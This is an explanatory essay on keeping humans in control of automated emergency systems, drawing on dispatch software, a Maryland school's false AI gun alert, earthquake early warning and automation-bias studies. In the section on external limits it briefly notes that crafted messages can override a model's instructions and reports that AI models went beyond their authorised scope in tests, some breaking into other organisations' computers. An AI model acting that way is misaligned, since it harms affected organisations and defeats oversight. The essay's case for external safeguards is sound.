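Safe defaults can be hard to choose. An electric door lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it can also let an intruder in. For a dispatch queue, a sensible default might be to return to the written protocol and treat every call the software had been handling as unsorted. This only works if staff still know how to sort calls by hand.

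Government advice on industrial systems follows similar lines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, power stations and railway signals. The agencies set out four principles:

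1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether there is a good case for using it in the plant at all.
3. Set up governance, with testing before and after installation.
4. Build in oversight and safety, including a way for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations.

The agencies want a human in the loop for important decisions and warn against letting large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) make safety decisions. They also favour having the plant send data out to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. This is the most literal kind of restricted permission, because an AI system with no path to a valve cannot open it. The agencies add that humans remain ultimately responsible for functional safety.

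The guidance is voluntary and does not cover most dispatch software. But it is relevant to floodgates, tunnel ventilation and water treatment, where a wrong command can cause an emergency. It also addresses the loss of manual skills, which a 911 centre could face after a few years of letting software sort its calls.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

A vendor can instruct a model not to take an action, or it can make the action impossible. For example, to stop an automated agent from closing calls about fires, the vendor could add "never close a call about a fire" to the model's instructions, or it could make the call-handling software reject the "close" command for any call that mentions smoke or fire.

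The instruction is weaker because a language model processes it alongside everything else, including the caller's words and any mistakes in the transcript. The model will usually comply, but an unusual call can produce an unusual response, and someone who knows how these models work can word a message to override the instruction. Testing can show that such failures are rare but can't rule them out, and the next update may change the result. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both disclosed that their models had gone beyond their authorised scope in tests, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers.

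An external limit for the downgrading tool could work as follows:

1. The model proposes a change in a fixed form, such as "lower call 4471 from priority 1 to priority 2".
2. A separate program checks whether the model's account may propose that kind of change.
3. The program shows the dispatcher the exact change and the caller's own words.
4. If the dispatcher approves, the program attaches the dispatcher's identity and a short time limit to that one change.
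5. The dispatch system carries out the change only if the approval is valid and matches it exactly.

If the model goes wrong, the worst it can do is make a bad proposal. That can still cause harm, because a persuasive summary may lead the dispatcher to approve it. The third step therefore includes the words "he's snoring" as well as the model's conclusion that the patient is asleep.

External limits are also cruder than instructions. A rule triggered by the word "fire" will flag a caller complaining about being fired and miss one who says the curtains are burning. An agency can reasonably use both, relying on instructions to improve the model's ordinary behaviour and external limits to prevent whatever must never happen. The conditions on the New Orleans crash-call agent suit external limits because ordinary software can check how busy the operators are and how far a caller is from a known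 crash.

### One-way authority

Under one-way authority, a system may raise a case's priority or queue it for human review, but may not refuse or downgrade it. For example, if priority 1 is the most urgent, the dispatch system uses the lower of the protocol's number and the model's. When the protocol gives 2 and the model gives 1, the call moves up to 1. If the numbers are reversed, the call stays at 1, and the model can only flag it for human review.

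The husband on the kitchen floor would have been much safer under this rule because his call would have kept the highest priority while it waited for review. A false alarm from such a system wastes an ambulance crew's time, but if the system misses an event, the patient is no worse off than under the protocol, at least if the queue is short.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, states the same rule for humanitarian aid, where "the system may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. AllotNet is a small model designed to rank households by who should receive aid first. A person sets the weights, judges each case and can veto. Nowak has not trained the model on real data and has tested it mainly on a synthetic population. Nowak also compared its scores with recorded food consumption in four real household surveys, but food consumption was one of the model's inputs, so some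 of the agreement was built in. Neither test shows whether the rule protects people in practice, so the paper is mainly useful as a clear statement of the rule.

A serious difficulty with the rule is that software that only ranks people can still exclude them when the money runs out before their turn. Nowak's own background material illustrates this. Novissi, a programme in Togo, used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. In the rural evaluation, it missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's alternative, selecting by area, would have missed between 55% and 67%, so the ranking was not unusually bad.

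A model that can raise a call's priority but not lower it can still make other calls wait longer, because the number of ambulances is limited. If a call is second in line and the model raises six others above it, the call becomes eighth, though nobody has downgraded it. An agency could cap the number of calls the model may raise in an hour, or require a person to review any call that has slipped more than a few places.

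A strict version of the rule would also leave the queue as long as before, because the New Orleans agent could hand callers over to a human but could not end their calls itself. A compromise would let the agent end a call provisionally and list the number for a call-back. This would help the passenger whose driver had stopped breathing, but only if somebody called back quickly enough.

Finally, escalating isn't always the safer choice. Sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it rarely hurts anybody, but sending armed police to a teenager whose snack was mistaken for a gun might. A rule that let a gun detection system escalate freely but never stand down would therefore restrict the wrong decision.

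### What happened at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a ride after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school's district, Baltimore County Public Schools, had used Omnilert's software since 2023.

According to the official statement reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, the district's procedure is for trained staff in its safety department to review each alert. They notify the police if they validate the alert, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and other staff receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

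There was an earlier check as well. Matthews reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff had looked at the image and forwarded it, and that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit that Allen and three other students later filed. The district and the county police give the following times in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28 2025 staff and community update* (2025):

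- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. As it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.
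- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The four students allege that officers forced all of them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, they support the district's sequence of events and explain the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report. The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal then tried to reach safety staff, heard from police that they had cleared the grounds, and only then noticed the cancellation. The inspector general found that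 zooming in on a phone screen could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text.

Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, and WMAR reports that this could create dangerous situations. By the time the first officer set off, a doubtful image that three people had dismissed was being described as a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who heard only that description had good reason to arrive with a gun drawn.

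The inspector general found that Omnilert had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, and to the way the object reflected light, rather than simply mistaking a chip bag for a gun. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was unconvinced, and he also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students. His doubt about the software is reasonable, because a system can ignore race and still make more errors with some groups than with others. Settling the question would require comparing error rates between groups.

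The students say that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, but Matthews notes that the inspector general's findings were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring screened out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If the inspector general's two figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags led to a justified police call. The human reviewers' work was therefore almost entirely cancelling alerts, so it mattered a great deal that their cancellations remained in effect.

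The inspector general recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format;
- train senior school staff and county police on the notification procedure twice a year.

The case for training was strong because the inspector general could not verify that administrators had received any before the system went live. District officials told investigators that administrators had been trained in person, but they could produce no attendance logs. The Baltimore Banner reported that the district accepted the recommendations, said it had retrained administrators and police in November, and maintained that the findings matched its own review.

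### Why the cancellation was not a veto

Omnilert and the district both said soon afterwards that the technology had worked as intended, The Baltimore Banner reported. This was true in a narrow sense, because the software flagged an object, people reviewed it within two minutes, and the alert did not reach the police through the official channel. The police came because the principal called the school resource officer, who contacted the precinct. The district had restricted the official channel but sent the alert to people who could reach the police another way.

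The cancellation at 7:06 stopped only the district's safety staff from acting on the alert. To work as a veto, it also had to reach either everyone else who had seen the alert and could act on it, or the officers on their way. There was ample time for this, since the first officer arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation. A police official had taken part in the review, but the precinct still responded to what sounded like a new report.

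Sending an alert to fewer people makes it less likely that someone will miss its cancellation. Suppose each person has a 98% chance of noticing a cancellation in time. With fifteen recipients, about one cancellation in four would leave somebody believing that there may be a gunman. With five recipients, it would be about one in ten. Most of those people would check before calling the police, but across thousands of alerts, a single person who doesn't check could cause an unnecessary police response.

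Sending alerts to several people makes it more likely that somebody will see a real one, which is the usual argument for a long list. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report published weeks after Kenwood, says that every alert needs human verification and that several people receive and follow up on alerts "for redundancy". That redundancy doesn't require fifteen people. If each recipient has an 80% chance of seeing an alert promptly, five recipients give a better than 99.9% chance that at least one will. This calculation assumes that people miss alerts independently, which wouldn't hold in a network failure, but adding ten more phones on the same network wouldn't solve that problem.

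A shorter list of recipients would not have fully solved the problem at Kenwood, because a school's principal will presumably always be on it. No design should prevent a principal from calling the police about a gun, either. But the software can make a cancellation very hard to miss. It could replace the picture with the word "cancelled" as soon as the reviewers decide, even if someone has already zoomed in. It could also ask each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation and prompt safety staff to phone anyone who does not. Before sending officers, the police could ask whether a report comes from a camera alert and, if so, check the alert's current status. Moving staff from text messages to the app helps make cancellations harder to miss, but only if the app shows the status on top of the enlarged image.

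Training alone seems a weak remedy by comparison. It would have taught the principal to contact the safety department first, and the principal did try to reach safety staff. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, a public record of the Kenwood case, also mentions a reported false alert from Omnilert at Parkville High School in November 2025, which led staff to move students. Better training in Kenwood's procedure can change how people respond to the first alert but cannot prevent it.

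*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that the students filed their lawsuit in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the district and the county. *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (CBS News, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as current and former students. They accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). This accusation is overstated because the district had a protocol and its safety staff followed it. A stronger complaint is that the protocol did not control what other recipients of the alert did. Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the district and police from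 using Omnilert until they introduce adequate verification procedures and training.

Other districts face the same design problem. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that four of the state's 24 school districts used AI to search camera footage for weapons in 2025 and that six were considering it. Under the law summarised in the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), the centre's final report was due by 1 December 2026, and its remit includes finding faster ways to report weapons to the police. Faster reporting would help if a student had a gun, but at Kenwood it would have brought armed officers sooner. Any faster route for alerts therefore needs to carry cancellations just as quickly.

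## Automatic action when there is no time for approval

Requiring a person to approve an action helps only if the people at risk can wait for the approval, and sometimes they can't. If a valve closes after the gas main has broken, or a train brakes after it has reached the buckled track, people may have died because of the time spent checking. This is the strongest argument against requiring approval every time. Earthquake early warning is a good test of this argument because seismologists can measure how many seconds are available.

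### From the first tremor to the brakes

An earthquake sends out a fast wave, at about 7 kilometres a second, which does little damage, and a slower one, at about 4, which does most of it. A warning system uses the gap between them:

1. Seismometers near the source detect the fast wave.
2. Software estimates the earthquake's position and size, then forecasts how strongly each district will shake.
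3. If the forecast reaches a fixed threshold, the system issues a warning without asking anyone.
4. Phones and loudspeakers sound. Receivers at railways, hospitals and factories compare the forecast for their own site with a preset limit, and then brake a train, stop a lift or shut a valve.

These systems mostly apply fixed rules, so calling them AI would be misleading. They are useful here because they have acted without approval for years and their owners publish the systems' mistakes.

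Japan issues a public earthquake warning when the forecast is for at least "lower 5" on the national intensity scale, or for strong, slow swaying of the kind that affects tall buildings, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's yearly review, *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024). The scale runs from 0 to 7 and measures the shaking at one place, unlike magnitude, which measures the earthquake itself.

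Japan began supplying earthquake warnings to railways in August 2006, according to its Cabinet Office. Web Japan's *Earthquake Early-Warning System* reports that when an earthquake struck Niigata the following July, railways around Tokyo had 30 to 60 seconds' notice and lifts at a disaster hospital stopped at the nearest floor. Local loudspeakers are now largely automatic too. In a national test in July 2026, 1,685 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities activated theirs without staff involvement, according to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *令和８年度全国瞬時警報システム全国一斉情報伝達試験の結果等について* (2026).

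### What ten seconds would cost

On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issued a public warning 3.8 seconds after the first detection, while the magnitude field still held a placeholder (JMA monthly record, *緊急地震速報の提供状況*, 2026). The system's estimate was 6.3 at 5.5 seconds and did not reach 7.1 until 26.6 seconds.

The damaging wave keeps moving while anyone waits for a better estimate. The table is based on JMA's times and depth for the earthquake and an assumed wave speed of 4 kilometres a second. It excludes the time a warning takes to reach a phone.

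| Warning issued | Distance from the epicentre within which strong shaking arrives first |
|---|---|
| 3.8 seconds after detection, as happened | about 21 km |
| Ten seconds later, after a person has checked it | about 65 km |
| 26.6 seconds after detection, when the estimate reached 7.1 | about 117 km |

A ten-second check would have made the area that received no warning nine times as large. A town 50 kilometres away would have lost all six seconds of its warning. People nearest the epicentre get no warning under any of these arrangements. The Japan Meteorological Agency acknowledges this limit in *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning*.

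### What false and missed warnings cost

On 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warned much of Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any ever recorded. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1. JMA withdrew the warning after eight minutes. Fourteen trams in Sapporo halted for several minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*. A bullet-train line also stopped, but its operator said the warning was not the direct cause.

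In the same incident, a system fault prevented NTT Docomo, a mobile network, from sending the alert to its subscribers' phones, as Jiji Press' *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し* reported. If the earthquake had been real, those subscribers would have had to rely on another channel.

On 4 December 2025, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) ShakeAlert system issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Communications faults corrupted the data from three, a fourth malfunctioned, and a fifth picked up city noise. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that people hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy.

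Missed events attract less attention. About two and a half hours after the Kumamoto earthquake, a smaller one produced lower-5 shaking there without a public warning, because JMA's system had forecast only intensity 4. In June, the system forecast lower 5 for a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate, but the shaking reached upper 6, three steps higher (Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026)). Phone owners got the same warning that an accurate forecast would have triggered, but a factory that had set its machines to stop at upper 5 might have kept them running.

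### When review is worth the delay

Whether to wait for a person depends on six quantities. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alert is true | 0.2 |
| L | Loss that immediate action averts if it is true | 20 |
| C | Cost of acting if it is false | 1 |
| r | Share of false alarms that the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| m | Share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.05 |
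| d | Share of L lost by waiting | 0.02 or 0.5 |

Acting at once has an expected value of pL − (1−p)C. If a person reviews the alert first, a true alert still helps only when the reviewer lets it through, and then only by the share of L that the delay has not destroyed. A false one does harm only when the reviewer misses it. The expected value of reviewing first is therefore p(1−m)(1−d)L − (1−p)(1−r)C. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays if:

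(1−p)rC > pL[1 − (1−m)(1−d)]

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping false alarms, and the right side is the benefit lost through delay and mistaken refusals. With the values in the table, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. If waiting loses 2% of the benefit, the right side is about 0.28 and review is worthwhile, but if waiting loses half, it is 2.1 and review does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when d is about 0.12, so review is worthwhile for this imaginary agency as long as waiting loses less than about 12% of the benefit.

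The comparison assumes that acting at once is better than doing nothing, which requires pL > (1−p)C. This holds in the example, where the two sides are 4 and 0.8. It would probably not hold for sending armed police to every object that gun detection software flags. In Maryland, where perhaps one flag in 2,500 justified a police call, a true alert would have to avert about 2,500 times the loss that a false one causes. If the condition fails, the system can be worth using only with review.

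Earthquakes are near the other extreme. JMA issued seven public warnings in June and July 2026, and shaking reached at least lower 5 in six of those cases. The sample is small, but it suggests a p of roughly 0.86. At that rate, a review that halved the benefit by delaying the warning would be worthwhile only if a false warning did more than three times as much harm as a true one prevented, even if the reviewer never made a mistake.

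No such reviewer exists, and a duty officer with ten seconds would have little information to judge by. During the Carson City alert, the officer would have had the same bad signals as the software. Whenever the reviewer has no independent information, r is likely to be low.

A delay can also be automatic, however. In August 2026 a Chinese institute sent out a magnitude 7.7 alert for an earthquake that measured 4.7. Its software had estimated 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began, then 6.4 at six seconds and 3.7 at seven, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). Waiting two seconds for the estimate to settle would have prevented most of the panic. In Kumamoto, the same wait would have widened the area without a warning from 21 to about 31 kilometres. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the loss from a human check.

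The formula also treats each alert as a separate event. If false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, C should include the resulting injuries, which are hard to estimate.

### Who may put a value on L and C

Engineers can estimate p, r, m and d from records and tests, but someone has to set L and C by deciding how many frightened people or stopped trains are acceptable to prevent a death. Every threshold for acting implies such a comparison, even though some people object to making one. Acting at once beats doing nothing when p is greater than C/(L+C), so an agency that acts only when an alert is at least 50% likely to be true is treating L and C as equal. If it acts at 5%, it is treating L as about nineteen times C.

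An agency can publish that ratio without putting a price on a life, and residents can argue about it. The decision should belong to an elected body, or to a regulator that answers to one, because false alarms may harm different people from those whom true alarms save. A vendor is badly placed to decide because it bears little of either loss directly and may care most about whichever error is more likely to bring a lawsuit. An operator shouldn't have to make the decision during an emergency.

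The public often notices thresholds only after something goes wrong. Six days after the Carson City alert, Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) and other members of Congress asked USGS what criteria it uses to issue alerts. In June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts for an earthquake in Mendocino County that they barely felt. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the system delivers alerts wherever it expects even "weak" shaking. That threshold may be reasonable for a phone alert, where C is small, but it would be too low for shutting off a city's gas.

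In some countries, no public body decides when to send an alert. Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system, but Google's Android alerts can reach phones there (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*). An alert from Google is surely better than none, but Venezuelans have no obvious forum for questioning the threshold that triggers it.

### When a learned model sets the trigger

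Fixed rules are not necessarily safe. JMA found that two programming faults had combined to produce the magnitude 9.9 warning, according to Kyodo News' *Japan's false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. After a false warning in 2020, JMA had added a rule that excluded stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source when calculating magnitude, but it accidentally left the rule out of a new system in 2022. The software also calculated the magnitude for one location and forecast the shaking from another. JMA had introduced a fix for this mismatch in 2023 but had not fully coded it, according to Jiji Press' *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス*.

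But JMA could find the missing rule, restore it and explain the error to the public within about a month. If a model trained on past earthquakes had produced the 9.9 estimate, JMA might have been able to show which signals influenced it, but it probably could not have pointed to one faulty instruction.

Retraining a learned model can change which events it scores as "80% likely" even when the approved threshold stays at 80%, so an approval should cover only one version of the model. Learned models are also harder to test because the events that matter most are rare. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued 298 public earthquake warnings between October 2007 and March 2024, but only one magnitude 9 earthquake struck Japan in that time.

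A learned model may still be worth using if it separates earthquakes from city noise better than the present rules, because a higher p weakens the case for waiting. An agency could let the model detect events but keep fixed limits on what it can trigger. Those limits also need checking. JMA announced a cap on implausible magnitudes in 2016, after a power fault at one station led to a false forecast of intensity 7 (Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016)). Ten years later, a magnitude of 9.9 was still sent out.

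### What to approve in advance

If nobody can approve an action when it happens, a responsible body can approve its conditions and limits beforehand. This is a pre-authorised action. For an automatic gas valve, the authorisation might look like this:

| What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Forecast intensity of upper 5 or more at the valve, based on at least two stations |
| Limits | The system may close this valve only, and a person must reopen it |
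| Expiry | After twelve months, or as soon as anyone changes the software |
| Approver | The network's safety director, by name, who can also withdraw it |
| Review | Within a week of every closure, and of every strong earthquake in which the valve stayed open |

Technical controls must enforce the expiry of an authorisation. The Chinese institute had lost its authorisation to distribute official alerts on 22 July, weeks before the false magnitude 7.7 alert. It still sent the alert to several brands of phone under the official network's name, according to Global Times' *China earthquake authority says institute violated rules over false magnitude-7.7 alert*. The phone makers' systems should have rejected the institute's alerts once its authorisation ended.

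A named approver matters because someone must be able to switch the automatic action off and explain why it was enabled. Naming an approver does not settle whether that person also deserves blame for a badly chosen threshold.

JMA's handling of a smaller error in August 2025 is a good model for review after use. Its system briefly estimated the magnitude of a 4.6 earthquake as 6.4 because two seabed stations had recorded values outside their set range. JMA stopped using both stations the same day, corrected the range and restored them a week later (Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025)). No public warning had gone out, so JMA was learning from an error that did little harm.

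### Whether this only moves an uninformed approval earlier

A sceptic could say that pre-authorisation replaces a dispatcher who clicks "accept" after three seconds with a committee that approves a threshold it doesn't understand. The committee's mistake would be worse, because it would apply to every later activation.

The objection is right about some approvals. Whoever accepted JMA's 2022 system presumably did not know that it lacked the 700-kilometre rule. But that person had time to find out, unlike a duty officer in October 2026. Running the new software on data from the 2020 false warning would probably have revealed the omission. Someone approving a system in advance can also look at error rates over hundreds of events, ask the people its errors would affect, and refuse approval until the test results improve.

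Someone who approves an automatic action in advance cannot know the facts of the particular case. For earthquakes this matters little, because a person would learn almost nothing useful in the few seconds available. It matters much more for a gun alert, because a second look at the picture can change the decision, and there is time for one in the minutes before officers arrive. It may be sensible to let a school lock its doors automatically, but approving an armed response in advance would mean acting without information that someone had time to use.

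One way to test whether an advance approval is informed is to ask the approver how many false activations to expect in a year, how many real events the system will miss, and what result would lead to withdrawal. An approver who can't answer has exercised little more judgment than the dispatcher who clicked to approve after three seconds.

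## How well human reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Waiting for a human reviewer makes sense only if they catch enough of the system's mistakes. The earlier formula for weighing delay against review used a hypothetical reviewer who stopped 80% of false alarms. In experiments, people's performance has ranged from much worse than this to somewhat better.

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as accepting the downgrade for the man on the kitchen floor, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with new AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

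### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In the most relevant trial for emergency dispatch, the problem was instead that dispatchers made little use of good advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Each second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

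On its own, the model recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. These figures cover 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests:

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of arrests recognised) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity (share of other calls correctly left alone) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

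The alerts made little difference to how many cardiac arrests the dispatchers recognised. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the computer suppressed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the alerts did not significantly increase how often they told callers to start resuscitation. In 22 calls, dispatchers missed the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

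Alerts may still have a modest benefit, since a rough calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned their sample around a ten-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. That rate was higher than the 77.5% for all arrests, probably because the trial compared only arrests that the model had recognised, which tend to be easier. The same dispatchers worked with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on the other calls.

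The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, fewer than one alert in five was correct, and the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues also concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, or about three extra ambulances a day across the city. Many agencies might accept that increase, at least when ambulances are available. This is a good argument for one-way authority, where the model sends an ambulance while the dispatcher keeps asking questions. However, the trial measured recognition, so we don't know how many more patients would have survived.

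The trial also can't show how often dispatchers wrongly accepted false alarms, because its main comparison left those calls out. It also provides little evidence about errors of omission. Dispatchers could tell the model was running on a call only if an alert appeared, so the absence of an alert gave them no reason to feel reassured, though it might in ordinary use.

### Following a robot away from the exit

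Other early experiments found that people trusted machines far too much. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a room and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, even though it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

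Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot that sometimes took volunteers into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. When the volunteers later opened the door onto a smoky corridor, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. The researchers had expected people who had seen the mistakes to ignore the robot.

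The project had 42 volunteers, including those in smaller follow-up tests. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 left by the marked exit. People began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers were mostly students, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Following it was also fairly reasonable, since smoke filled the corridor they had used and a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might know a better way out. That reasoning explains the dark room less well. According to Georgia Tech, participants in earlier computer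 simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so urgency may have contributed.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people abandon a judgement they have already made. The setting was military, but the task was to identify a threat from an unclear image, which police also do.

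Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians.
2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random.
4. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

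The laboratory experiment had 135 participants, and an online version had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The online result was below the 50% expected from random guessing because participants gave up answers that were mostly right.

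The robot's appearance influenced participants much less than its answers did. Online participants changed their own answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text. An agency therefore can't expect to stop reviewers from deferring to its software by making the software look less human.

Changing an answer could be reasonable. Online participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves, and someone who believes that a partner is usually right should often defer to it. That belief was mistaken, but participants had no chance to correct it because they never learned whether an answer was right. Copenhagen's dispatchers could often discover during a call that an alert was false, which may help explain why they were more sceptical. But Robinette's volunteers followed their robot even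 after seeing it fail, so experience of errors does not always prevent misplaced trust.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military procedures and say that future research should include people with relevant expertise, such as police and emergency medical staff.

### What newer studies add

Recent studies of medical specialists are more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. The main question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good on this question.

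*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found even less harm. In its crossover trial, each pathologist worked both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. Those 12 cases were a tenth of the model's errors. However, the model was very accurate, and its developers reported the results.

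These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, while Holbrook's figures are shares of only the cases in which the robot disagreed. Even so, specialists with a clear image seem to resist wrong advice much better than volunteers who got only a glimpse. Dispatchers are probably somewhere in between, because they are trained but often have only a frightened caller's description to go on.

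Trials with large language models raise a different difficulty. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three randomised trials with doctors:

- Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.
- Goh and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.
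- Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again the pair did not automatically beat the AI.

An agency may still have reason to pay for a reviewer even if adding a doctor doesn't improve the model's answers on average. Average results don't show how reviewers handle the cases that matter most in an emergency, and a reviewer who slightly worsens many ordinary answers but stops one fatal mistake may be worth having. Dispatchers can also ask the caller another question, while a reviewer in a test can usually judge only the information provided. But the trials undermine the assumption that a person and a model together must be safer than either alone.

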